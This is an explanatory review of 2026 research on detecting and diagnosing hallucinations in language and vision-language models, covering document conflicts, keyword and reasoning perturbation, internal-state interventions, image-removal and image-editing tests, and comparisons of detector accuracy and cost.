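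Luo and colleagues then gave the models realistic writing tasks. One task asked for help updating a hospital's protocol for chest wounds, using a document that recommends draining the space around the lungs when the patient needs fluid drained from around the heart. GPT-5.4 tended to complete such tasks and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely to refuse. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, whose errors are also the hardest for users to catch. They flagged conflicts about as often when the text was for personal notes as when it was for an official document.

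Models that report conflicts between a document and what they learned in training sometimes flag correct documents. A customer who asks about a shop's returns policy doesn't need to hear that most other shops allow 30 days. Responses that report a conflict are also harder to score than those that give only one answer. A program that searches for the old and new answers will find both in "The document has 1944, but the war ended in 1945", so a person or another model has to judge the response.

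#### How the rule changes the score

The 100 responses counted earlier show how much the choice matters. Suppose 12 of the 78 that give the new answer mention the conflict, as do 10 of the 13 that give the old one.

| Response | Number | Follow | Resist | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer, no comment | 66 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| New answer, conflict mentioned | 12 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
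| Old answer, no comment | 3 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Old answer, conflict mentioned | 10 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Both answers, no choice | 1 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| A third answer, or none | 8 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Total passes** | **100** | **78** | **13** | **23** |

The same model scores 78%, 13% or 23%. Publishing the counts in the first column would let readers apply whichever rule suits their use.

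A tester can also avoid much of the dispute by stating the rule in the prompt. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence at most 12% of the time when told to use their own knowledge, and essentially always when told to use only the document. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it at least half the time when told to use their own knowledge, which is a failure under any of the three rules because the instruction was so clear.

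## Can altering the question, the reasoning or the internal states locate the cause of an error?

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has learned every fact it needs. Since such an error involves no document to alter, a tester can instead alter a phrase in the question, the model's reasoning or the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, and see which alteration changes the result.

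### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called ScientistQA to study these errors. Each question is about two scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles. Gemini wrote a description that fits both, followed by one fact that rules one of them out. The model being tested has to choose between the two names. It also answers two separate questions that test whether it knows how the deciding fact applies to each scientist.

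Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both of these separate questions correctly for 76% of the 2,925 items. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini's low rate may be partly due to its role in writing the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight were zero.

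The results don't support the explanation that models simply prefer the more famous scientist. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but in every setting the models made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suspect the errors come from narrower associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field. Their test only compares answers, so it can't show which association caused a given error.

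### The pull of a single phrase

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong and colleagues look for the words responsible for a model's error. One of their questions asks whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. Both men were associated with the label, but Clapton was also associated with the All-Stars. The model chooses him instead of Stewart, the correct answer.

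Their explanation is that the two clues activate competing associations. The model may have learned to link Warner Bros. Records much more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart. If so, the mention of the label can outweigh the clue that rules out Clapton.

To measure this pull, they calculate a margin between the two names:

margin = average log-probability of the wrong name's tokens − average log-probability of the right name's tokens

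A positive margin means the model prefers the wrong name. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method neutralises one keyword at a time by replacing its embeddings with the model's average embedding, which removes most of the keyword's meaning without moving any other word. The keyword's effect is the margin before the change minus the margin after it.

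Suppose the margin is +0.4 in favour of Clapton, the wrong answer. If neutralising "Warner Bros. Records" lowers the margin to −0.3, that phrase has an effect of 0.7 and was pushing the model towards Clapton. If neutralising "All-Stars" instead raises the margin to +0.9, that phrase has an effect of −0.5 and was pushing the model towards the right answer.

Tong and colleagues tested whether these effects change actual answers. They took 91 questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered wrongly and that contained two keywords with opposite effects, then sampled ten new answers under each condition.

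| Words neutralised | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The keyword favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The keyword favouring the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both keywords | 25.9% | 70.5% |
| Random words, matched to the keyword favouring the wrong answer | 38.0% | 60.1% |

The random words had as many tokens as the keyword and, where possible, a similar position in the question. Neutralising them made almost no difference, so the improvement in the second row came from neutralising the keyword. But even with the keyword neutralised, the model still gave the wrong answer almost half the time, so the keyword was only part of the cause.

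### Why a large effect doesn't indicate an error

Right answers also depend on keywords. The average effect of a keyword had a magnitude of 0.453 across 454 wrong answers and 0.500 across 612 right ones, compared with 0.037 and about 0 for random words. These averages are imperfect measures of influence because positive and negative effects partly cancel out, but they give no reason to expect that flagging large effects would single out the errors.

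The direction of the effect matters more, as it does for Feng's altered claims, but measuring it this way requires knowing which answer is right. A detector knows only which answer the model chose. It therefore uses the margin of the chosen name over the alternative, and the method looks at what happens to that margin once the most influential words are gone. It has four steps:

1. Divide the question into two-word pieces, neutralise each piece in turn and record how the margin changes.
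2. Delete the piece with the largest effect.
3. Repeat the first step on the shortened question.
4. Give the results of both rounds, along with some of the model's internal states, to a classifier that predicts whether the original answer was right.

If a misleading phrase caused a wrong answer, deleting it should shift the model toward the right answer, which the remaining evidence supports, whereas deleting the best clue to a right answer should lower the model's confidence without strongly favoring another answer.

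Two of Tong and colleagues' examples show the difference. In one, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Removing a phrase about receiving an honorary doctorate made it prefer Hawking by 0.33. In the other, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63, and removing a mention of the Canada Gairdner award reduced the margin to 0.01. The margin moved by 1.00 for the wrong answer and 1.62 for the right one, so judging by the size of the change would have flagged the right answer as the error. The model switched to a clear preference for the other candidate only in the Higgs example.

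### Can training frequency create these associations?

The model does seem to associate the keywords with particular people. Tong and colleagues had it describe each candidate from the questions it had answered wrongly. It mentioned the keyword in 41% of descriptions of the person whose profile contained it and in 8% of descriptions of the other person.

One experiment tested whether frequency in the training data can produce such ties by continuing to train three small models on sentences about 50 pairs of invented people. Each person appeared in 40 sentences. In the balanced version, each person appeared twice with each of two invented institutions. In the most unbalanced version, one person in each pair appeared twice with the first institution and 28 times with the second, and the other person had the reverse.

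The test questions then mentioned one of the institutions. The prompt linked both people to it, so the institution gave no reason to choose either. The models still favoured the person they had seen with it more often. The table shows the difference in margin between questions mentioning the institution tied to the wrong person and those mentioning the one tied to the right person.

| Model | Balanced training | Most unbalanced training |
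|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.028 | 0.232 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.002 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.013 | 0.564 |

The difference tended to grow with the imbalance in all nine training runs, three for each model. Each run started from the same version of the model and varied only how often people and institutions appeared together, so the trend is strong evidence that frequency can create a misleading preference. It's weaker evidence about the Clapton error, because the original training data is unknown and the effect in Llama was small.

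### How well keyword perturbation detects errors

The table shows the detector's AUC with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The "known facts" row includes only questions for which a separate check showed that the model knew the relevant facts. All three models scored the same set of answers, written by Llama, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
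|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, known facts | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.739 | 0.720 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |

The drop between the first two rows fits the explanation, since deleting a misleading phrase can't reveal a fact that the model never learned. Tong and colleagues treat misleading phrases as the source of only one of four types of error. They suggest that a mistake in mathematics is often spread over several steps instead of coming from a single phrase.

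The second round adds less than the theory might suggest. With Llama on the known facts, a classifier that used only the first round reached 0.886, and one that used both reached 0.910. The classifier does well with the first round alone because it uses more than the size of the effects, including the direction of each change and the model's internal states. In another comparison, using only internal states from the unaltered question gave 0.894, and adding the changes caused by perturbation raised this to 0.910.

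Perturbation helped more on types of subject the classifier had not been trained on. When Tong and colleagues trained the classifier on scientists and tested it on athletes, musicians and buildings, adding the changes raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.896 with Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 with Qwen.

The method also needs a second candidate answer. In ScientistQA, one of the two names is always right, so detecting an error also identifies the right answer, which is rarely possible with an ordinary user's question. For GSM8K, a language model had to write the alternative. In a version with no second candidate, the AUC on the known facts fell from 0.902 to 0.866 with Llama and from 0.861 to 0.758 with Qwen.

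Training the classifier also requires answers labelled right or wrong, and the full method requires access to the model's internal states. For each question, the method scored about 76 versions and took 2.65 seconds on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. Using the model's attention to choose which pieces to test cut the time by 37%, with little loss of accuracy on most benchmarks.

### Perturbing the reasoning

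Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. A tester could delete or reword a step in that reasoning. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the text unchanged and alters the model's internal state where the reasoning ends.

Zhang and colleagues add a small amount of random noise to the last reasoning token's hidden state (the list of numbers a layer produces for it) at a layer near the output. The model then writes its answer from the altered state. The answer's stability is the share of attempts that produce the original answer.

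For example, suppose a model reasons about a 30-day return period and concludes that a customer has until 31 March. If five of six perturbed attempts also give 31 March, the stability is 5/6, or about 0.83. Zhang and colleagues expect wrong answers to be less stable because the model's internal state supports them less firmly. A simple cut-off on stability classified Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers as right or wrong with 80.7% accuracy. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers were right. If 80% were, labelling every answer right would have been almost as accurate.

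Perturbing every new answer would be slow, so the full method does it only during training. It generates six perturbed answers for each question and has the model judge which agree with the original. It then learns a transformation of the answers' hidden states that brings agreeing answers closer together and moves disagreeing ones apart. To check a new answer, it runs an existing detector on the transformed state.

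The table shows each detector's AUC with Qwen3-8B before and after the transformation. Contrast-consistent search and EigenScore need no labels, while the supervised probe is a small classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

| Detector | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.669 | 0.866 | 0.580 | 0.904 |
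| Supervised probe | 0.787 | 0.837 | 0.779 | 0.899 |
| EigenScore | 0.558 | 0.738 | 0.634 | 0.635 |

Editing the text of the reasoning worked less well. On TruthfulQA, the supervised probe reached an AUC of 0.792 when trained on answers produced by masking parts of the reasoning. Deleting parts gave 0.734, which is worse than no transformation, and paraphrasing gave 0.494, about the same as guessing. Noise added too early disrupted all the reasoning that followed, while noise added halfway through the answer had less effect because the words already written constrained the rest.

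This method detects fragile answers but does not locate the mistake behind them, because random noise doesn't correspond to any particular step. Like the tests with altered claims, it can miss a firm false belief.

### CausalGaze

*CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes inside the model by examining attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw information from earlier tokens. An attention weight measures how much a token draws from each earlier one. CausalGaze turns a model's answer into a network in which the tokens' hidden states are the points and the attention weights are the connections. A detector trained on labelled answers then classifies the whole network as factual or hallucinated.

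Most of the connections are irrelevant to whether the answer is true. CausalGaze therefore estimates the importance of each one:

sensitivity = |attention weight × gradient|

The gradient here is how quickly the detector's error would change if the weight changed slightly. A connection with a weight of 0.60 and a gradient of 0.01 has a sensitivity of 0.006. One with a weight of 0.30 and a gradient of 0.50 has a sensitivity of 0.15, so it matters more despite its lower weight. CausalGaze uses these values to strengthen some connections and weaken others before the detector makes its decision.

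This intervention changes only the detector's input, after the model has finished its answer. Kong and colleagues call it counterfactual and say it traces the causes of hallucinations, but the model never runs with the altered attention weights, so the results can't show whether a different weight would have led to a different answer. A high sensitivity means that the detector relies on a connection, but that connection may not have influenced the model at all.

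The gains in detection are also uneven. On TruthfulQA, CausalGaze's AUC was 0.8805 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.8803 for HaluGNN, an earlier detector that uses the unaltered connections. With Qwen2 7B the scores were 0.868 and 0.839, and with Mistral 7B they were 0.885 and 0.865. These scores appear in an earlier version of the paper, which gives the improvement on TruthfulQA as 3.3%. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives it as over 5.2%. Removing the gradients lowered the F1 score in most tests, but raised it from 0.828 to 0.840 on a set of science questions with Qwen2 7B.

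### Swapping evidence inside the model

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, intervene in the model's computation. They start with two prompts that differ only in the content of the evidence, like the shop's policy with 30 days and with 45. They then compare the residual stream in the two runs, which is the running total for each token to which every layer adds its output.

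Subtracting one run's residual stream from the other's isolates the effect of the changed evidence on the model's internal state. Chen and colleagues added this difference to the run with the altered evidence. In the shop example, that would be like inserting the internal trace of "30 days" while the prompt still has 45. This restored the original behaviour 81% of the time on average over three models, compared with 21% for a mismatched difference.

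The evidence therefore leaves a usable trace inside the model, but the model may still write something else. To find out when the trace determines the answer, Chen and colleagues calculated the part of the attention output that comes directly from the evidence for each new token, then removed or amplified it. The evidence stayed in the prompt, unlike in tests that delete whole documents.

One experiment took hallucinated answers from RAGTruth, cut each one off just before the invented fact, and had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue from there. The models gave the fact supported by the evidence about 62% of the time with the route intact, compared with 8% to 14% when it was removed.

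Chen and colleagues also amplified the evidence's contribution in cases where a model had chosen the wrong word. Quadrupling it raised the share of continuations with the supported fact from 28.8% to 57.5%. A random change of the same size gave 25.0%, so the improvement did not come just from disturbing the model. The evidence apparently had too little influence at the deciding word, at least in the cases that amplification corrected.

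The percentages imply only about 80 cases, so the 57.5% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. More than 40% of the continuations still lacked the supported fact, and the same treatment almost never corrected failures to follow a rule in the prompt. The calculation also covers only the direct influence of evidence on an answer, although evidence can also influence it indirectly, for instance by changing how the model processes the question.

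### What an intervention proves about causes

A probe can predict errors from hidden states without revealing their cause. If a model makes more mistakes on long questions, for example, a probe might succeed by detecting length. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguishes a successful probe, which shows that information can be read from a hidden state, from an intervention, which tests what happens when the state changes. If a targeted change corrects an answer and a control change of the same size doesn't, the altered part had a causal effect on that answer.

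Activation patching, a standard technique, runs a model on an original input and a corrupted one, then copies a hidden state from the first run into the second to see whether the original answer returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this test can't prove that the copied state is the only cause if it succeeds, or that the state is irrelevant if it fails. Two phrases that both point to Clapton can hide each other's effect, as can duplicated passages in a document.

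An intervention can also put the model into a state that it would never reach on its own. An averaged embedding doesn't correspond to any real word, and quadrupling the evidence's contribution takes it far from its normal level. A changed answer may then show what the model can be made to do rather than what it usually does. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds that two interventions with the same effect on behaviour can correspond to different internal representations.

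Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that an intervention can correct most errors and still explain little about them. They studied a model that browses websites by choosing actions from a list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list; for example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist. A probe predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. Shifting the hidden states along a direction found by a probe corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, applying the shift to every action would correct about 574 and spoil about 98.

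But the shift lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction was partly tied to the format. Aghzal and colleagues also tried to trace the errors to particular attention heads and to particular feed-forward blocks, which process each token on its own. Their best combination of changes corrected only 8.9% of the errors. Even finding the responsible part of the prompt was difficult, because in about half of the valid steps the model had already used the same value earlier. When they corrupted the list, the model recovered the value from its record of past actions.

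## Does a model that is shown an image use it?

A vision-language model can often answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. If a user uploads a photograph of a dog and asks how many legs the dog has, the answer "four" is weak evidence that the model used the photograph, because it is right for almost any dog. A tester can check by changing the image and keeping the question the same.

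| Change | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | The question alone | There is no image. |
| Blanking | An all-black image | The image is blank. |
| Swapping | A photograph of a bicycle | There is no dog in the image. |
| Masking | The dog with its legs covered | The legs aren't visible. |
| Blurring | The dog in focus against a blurred background | Four |
| Editing | The same dog with an extra leg | Five |

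### Answering without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. They sent models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

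The wording of a prompt can encourage a model to invent answers about a missing image. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more willing than earlier models to invent answers, partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. A fair test has to let the model report that the image is missing, which such a format does not.

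Invented descriptions can still lead to right answers. Asadi and colleagues ran four frontier models on six benchmarks and report that the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. That figure includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions could keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The share calculated from some of the published counts is also lower. Gemini 3 Pro kept just under half of its accuracy on one set of medical questions, answering 37.9% correctly without images and 77.8% with them.

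They trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat the frontier models on unseen questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, although it could not process images. The questions evidently contain patterns that reveal many of the answers.

Asadi and colleagues therefore apply a version of the closed-book filter, removing every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image. This left 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A score below chance is possible because the filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image. If the model ignored the images and repeated those answers, it would score zero.

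### Why training allows it

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions with blank images, wrong images of the same type and wrong images of another type. Before any extra training, the models answered in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases as if they had the right image.

Ahmed and colleagues trace this to ordinary training, which rewards a right answer whatever its source. The most that a model can reduce its average loss by using the image is

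benefit = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question and image)

H is the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the answer given what follows the vertical bar. Suppose 99 of 100 training photographs show dogs with four legs and one shows a dog with three. A model that ignores the photographs and assigns probabilities of 0.99 to "four" and 0.01 to "three" has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0 for a model that reads every photograph perfectly. Because this difference is small, training puts little pressure on the model to look at the legs. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues therefore add such images to the training data.

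### Removing images from medical tests

The effect of removing images varies with both the benchmark and the model. *PathoJev* (2026) reports these accuracies for two versions of a pathology model.

| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | OmniMedVQA | 75.3% | 39.8% |
| 9 billion parameters | PathVQA | 94.6% | 62.1% |
| 27 billion parameters | PathVQA | 95.1% | 86.2% |

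The two models are about equally accurate on PathVQA with the images, but the larger one is much more accurate without them. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered the accuracy of all five models tested by roughly 25%, and their reasoning scores by more.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) found that models generally did better without the image than without the question text. This is weak evidence that they make little use of images, because a model without the question has to work out from the answer options what to look for.

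Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right with images and 60 right without them. The images may have corrected 10 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 30 and made 20 wrong. *JMed48k* (2026) separates these cases by counting how many of 2,579 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams each model gets right in both conditions, in only one, or in neither.

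### Swapping one X-ray for another

Swapping the image for another avoids the problem of how a model behaves without one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models whether X-rays showed particular findings, such as pneumonia, then substituted another patient's X-ray. The answer should change if the new X-ray has the opposite label for the finding and stay the same if it has the same label, so the same-label swap is a control edit. The table shows how many originally correct answers changed.

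| Model | Same label | Opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med 7B | 0% | 0% |

The top three models use the X-ray, but when their correct answers become wrong, they still give about half of them. Mistral changes its answers about as often when the label stays the same as when it changes, and LLaVA-Med answers "Yes" to everything.

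Removing the X-rays would have led to a different conclusion. Without an X-ray, Gemma declined all questions about findings, while Qwen repeated 64.3% of its correct answers. Replacing the X-ray with an unrelated image can also give results that are hard to interpret. When the replacement was a photograph of a cat, the top three models answered "No" whenever they answered at all. A model that had also answered "No" for the X-ray may seem to have ignored the change, but "No" is correct for the photograph, which shows no pneumonia.

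Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the top three models' correct answers, while a mask of the same size in a far corner changed between 3.0% and 9.8%. The marked region clearly affected the answers, but most correct answers stayed the same without it. Some X-rays had a second marked region that stayed visible, so part of the evidence may have remained.

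### The animal with an extra leg

An edited image can show whether a model reports what is in the picture or what is usual. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw familiar animals from the side and then add one leg to each. They discarded unclear pictures by hand, leaving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

Suppose a model is shown a picture of a puma with five legs and asked how many legs it has. The answer "five" matches the image, "four" is the usual number, and "six" is an ordinary miscount.

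The five models tested were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images, but counted the legs correctly in only 2.12% of the edited animal pictures. Across seven types of image, including altered logos, flags and chessboards, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the expected wrong answer.

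The errors do not seem to come mainly from the vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoders' output, and it reached 95.26% accuracy on the leg-counting task, so the encoders had captured the extra leg. Removing the background from the images raised the models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that a familiar scene makes the models more likely to give the usual answer.

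Newer models still make these errors. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and edited images. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the edited images and another wrong number for 11.4%. These scores are not directly comparable with Vo and colleagues', because the images differ and *CounterCount*'s questions offered four options.

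Models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when the edit removed a part, such as one of four legs, and 22% to 36% of the time when it added one. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture.

Telling the models that some images had been altered raised average accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points. Letting four of the open-weight models reason before answering raised their average accuracy by 3.8 points. The main results are for models with reasoning switched off, so they may understate how well GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 count in normal use.

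Accuracy also depends on the type of image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 15.1% of edited images and gave the usual answer in 84.5%. On edited industrial images, it was right 85.1% of the time.

### Detecting errors in clinical descriptions

Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, check a finished description of a medical scan. ("LVLM" stands for large vision-language model.) They leave the scan alone and alter the name of what the description claims is there:

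1. GPT-4.1 mini extracts each entity that should be visible, such as "left kidney".
2. The method chooses an alternative that should not occupy the same place, such as "right kidney".
3. A separate verifier, a small model trained to locate things in medical scans, draws a box around each of the two.
4. The method scores the entity from the verifier's confidence in the two boxes and how much they overlap.

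One way to measure confidence is to have the verifier draw the box several times and see how closely the results agree. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it runs from 0 to 1. The score is

uncertainty = 1 − (confidence in the entity − overlap × confidence in the alternative)

In one example, the verifier locates a brain tumour with a confidence of 0.839 and finds nothing for the alternative, "a normal brain". The uncertainty is 1 − 0.839 = 0.161, so the claim passes. In another, a description wrongly mentions a normal right kidney. The verifier's confidence is 0.536 for the kidney and 0.954 for the alternative, "thoracic cavity". The published uncertainty of 0.815 implies an overlap of about 0.37. Without the alternative, the uncertainty would have been 1 − 0.536 = 0.464, and the false claim would have passed a cut-off of 0.6.

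Song and colleagues tested the detector on 1,904 pairs of scans and descriptions, about half of which contained hallucinations. On MRI scans, it caught 92% to 97% of the hallucinations, and 90% to 94% of its flags were right. On CT scans, it caught only 60% to 63%, and 60% to 68% of its flags were right. They write that it has the highest precision on both types of scan, but in their results other detectors have higher precision on the CT descriptions that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote.

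When confidence came from repeated boxes, the comparison with an alternative raised the AUC from 0.357, which is worse than guessing, to 0.881. But Song and colleagues produced the test hallucinations by prompting models with mutually exclusive labels, much like the alternatives their detector uses, so natural errors may be harder to catch. Like MetaRAG, the method tests whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the model used that evidence.

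### Why attention can mislead

A model's attention to the image as it writes each word may not show whether it is using the image. Earlier researchers found that models attended more to the image when writing words for real objects than for hallucinated ones. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern can come from where the words appear in the text.

The study examined descriptions of 5,000 photographs written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model. Attention to the image falls as a description gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to appear later in the description. The invented figures below show how these two patterns can reverse a trend.

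| Position | Attention, real objects | Attention, hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.30 (80 words) | 0.32 (20 words) |
| Late | 0.10 (20 words) | 0.12 (80 words) |
| **All words** | **0.26** | **0.16** |

The hallucinated objects receive more attention at both positions but less overall, because most of them appear late. This reversal is Simpson's paradox. Zohrabi and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where hallucinated objects received as much attention as real ones, or more, at most positions. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because first mentions receive more attention than later ones and models repeat real objects more often. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

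Their detector, HaloProbe, therefore makes two estimates of the probability that an object is real. One, *f*, uses detailed attention patterns and the model's confidence, and comes from training data balanced so that position and repetition can't give away the answer. The other, *g*, uses only position and repetition. HaloProbe combines them as

probability = fg ÷ [fg + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

If *f* is 0.60 and *g* is 0.90, the result is 0.54 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.93. HaloProbe classified 90.0% of objects correctly, with an AUC of 0.935, but calling every object real would be right more than 84% of the time.

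Changing the image can avoid the problem with attention. As with the likelihood gap, a tester can keep the description fixed and compare the probability of "bench" when the model sees the original photograph to its probability when the bench is edited out. The word's position and preceding text are the same in both runs, so neither position nor repetition can explain a change in its probability. They can still distort comparisons between different words. A late word may depend more on the preceding text, so its probability may change less even when the object is real. A detector that uses the size of the change therefore needs to compare words at similar positions.

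## How do these tests compare with other hallucination detectors?

Most hallucination detectors leave the model's input unchanged. Some compare several answers to the same question, some examine the model's internal states, and others use a second model to check the answer against a document. When a trustworthy document is available, the best checking models are more accurate than the counterfactual tests that researchers have compared them with. Without one, counterfactual tests sometimes do better than the alternatives. But flawed benchmarks inflate many published scores, so detectors are hard to rank.

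### The alternatives

Sampling detectors run the same question through the model several times and measure how well the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), checks whether the extra answers support or contradict the first one. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) detected hallucinations with semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

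Suppose a shop's chatbot answers "30 days" five times, "thirty days" three times and "14 days" twice. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.03. Grouping "30 days" with "thirty days" gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy falls to −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50, because a difference in spelling no longer counts as disagreement.

Sampling misses errors that a model repeats every time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) traces some of these errors to misleading associations in the training data.

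Probes are classifiers that check a model's hidden states for signs of error. They need only one run of the model, so they can flag invented names, dates and citations while it is still generating text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) demonstrates this with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a verifier called MiniCheck to estimate whether a document supports a sentence. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model asked to do the same job without special training. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared six kinds of detection metric and got the best overall results from language models, particularly GPT-4. *PROBE* (2026) found that judges have the most trouble finding the relevant evidence and do considerably better when the tester splits the task into steps.

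### Finding unsupported sentences

Bouke compared the likelihood gap with other detectors on the same sentences and documents. The table lists each detector's AUC, which measures how well it ranked individual sentences. The sensitivity classifier is the trained version of Bouke's test. The natural language inference model and AlignScore are verifiers.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
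|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Sensitivity classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| Natural language inference model | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The RAGTruth test had 1,591 sentences, of which 213 contained hallucinations. MiniCheck and the judge were significantly better than the sensitivity classifier. On RAGBench, where a model can often answer from memory, only the judge was significantly better than the classifier.

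MiniCheck did best when it was given the whole context at once. When it was given one passage at a time, its AUC on RAGTruth was 0.792, not significantly different from the classifier's 0.773.

Bouke also added the sensitivity measurements to each of the other detectors. On RAGTruth, this raised the AUC of the natural language inference model from 0.721 to 0.793. When AlignScore and MiniCheck read one passage at a time, it raised their AUCs from 0.765 to 0.815 and from 0.792 to 0.832. But the two strongest detectors gained little or nothing. MiniCheck with the whole context went from 0.831 to 0.832, and the judge fell from 0.853 to 0.844. Adding the measurements to the weaker version of MiniCheck therefore worked only about as well as using the stronger version without them.

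### What each check costs

Bouke estimated the computation that each detector needs per sentence, in billions of arithmetic operations.

| Detector | Model that does the scoring | AUC on RAGTruth | Operations per sentence (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | 1.5 billion parameters | 0.717 | 429 |
| MiniCheck | Its own trained model | 0.831 | 717 |
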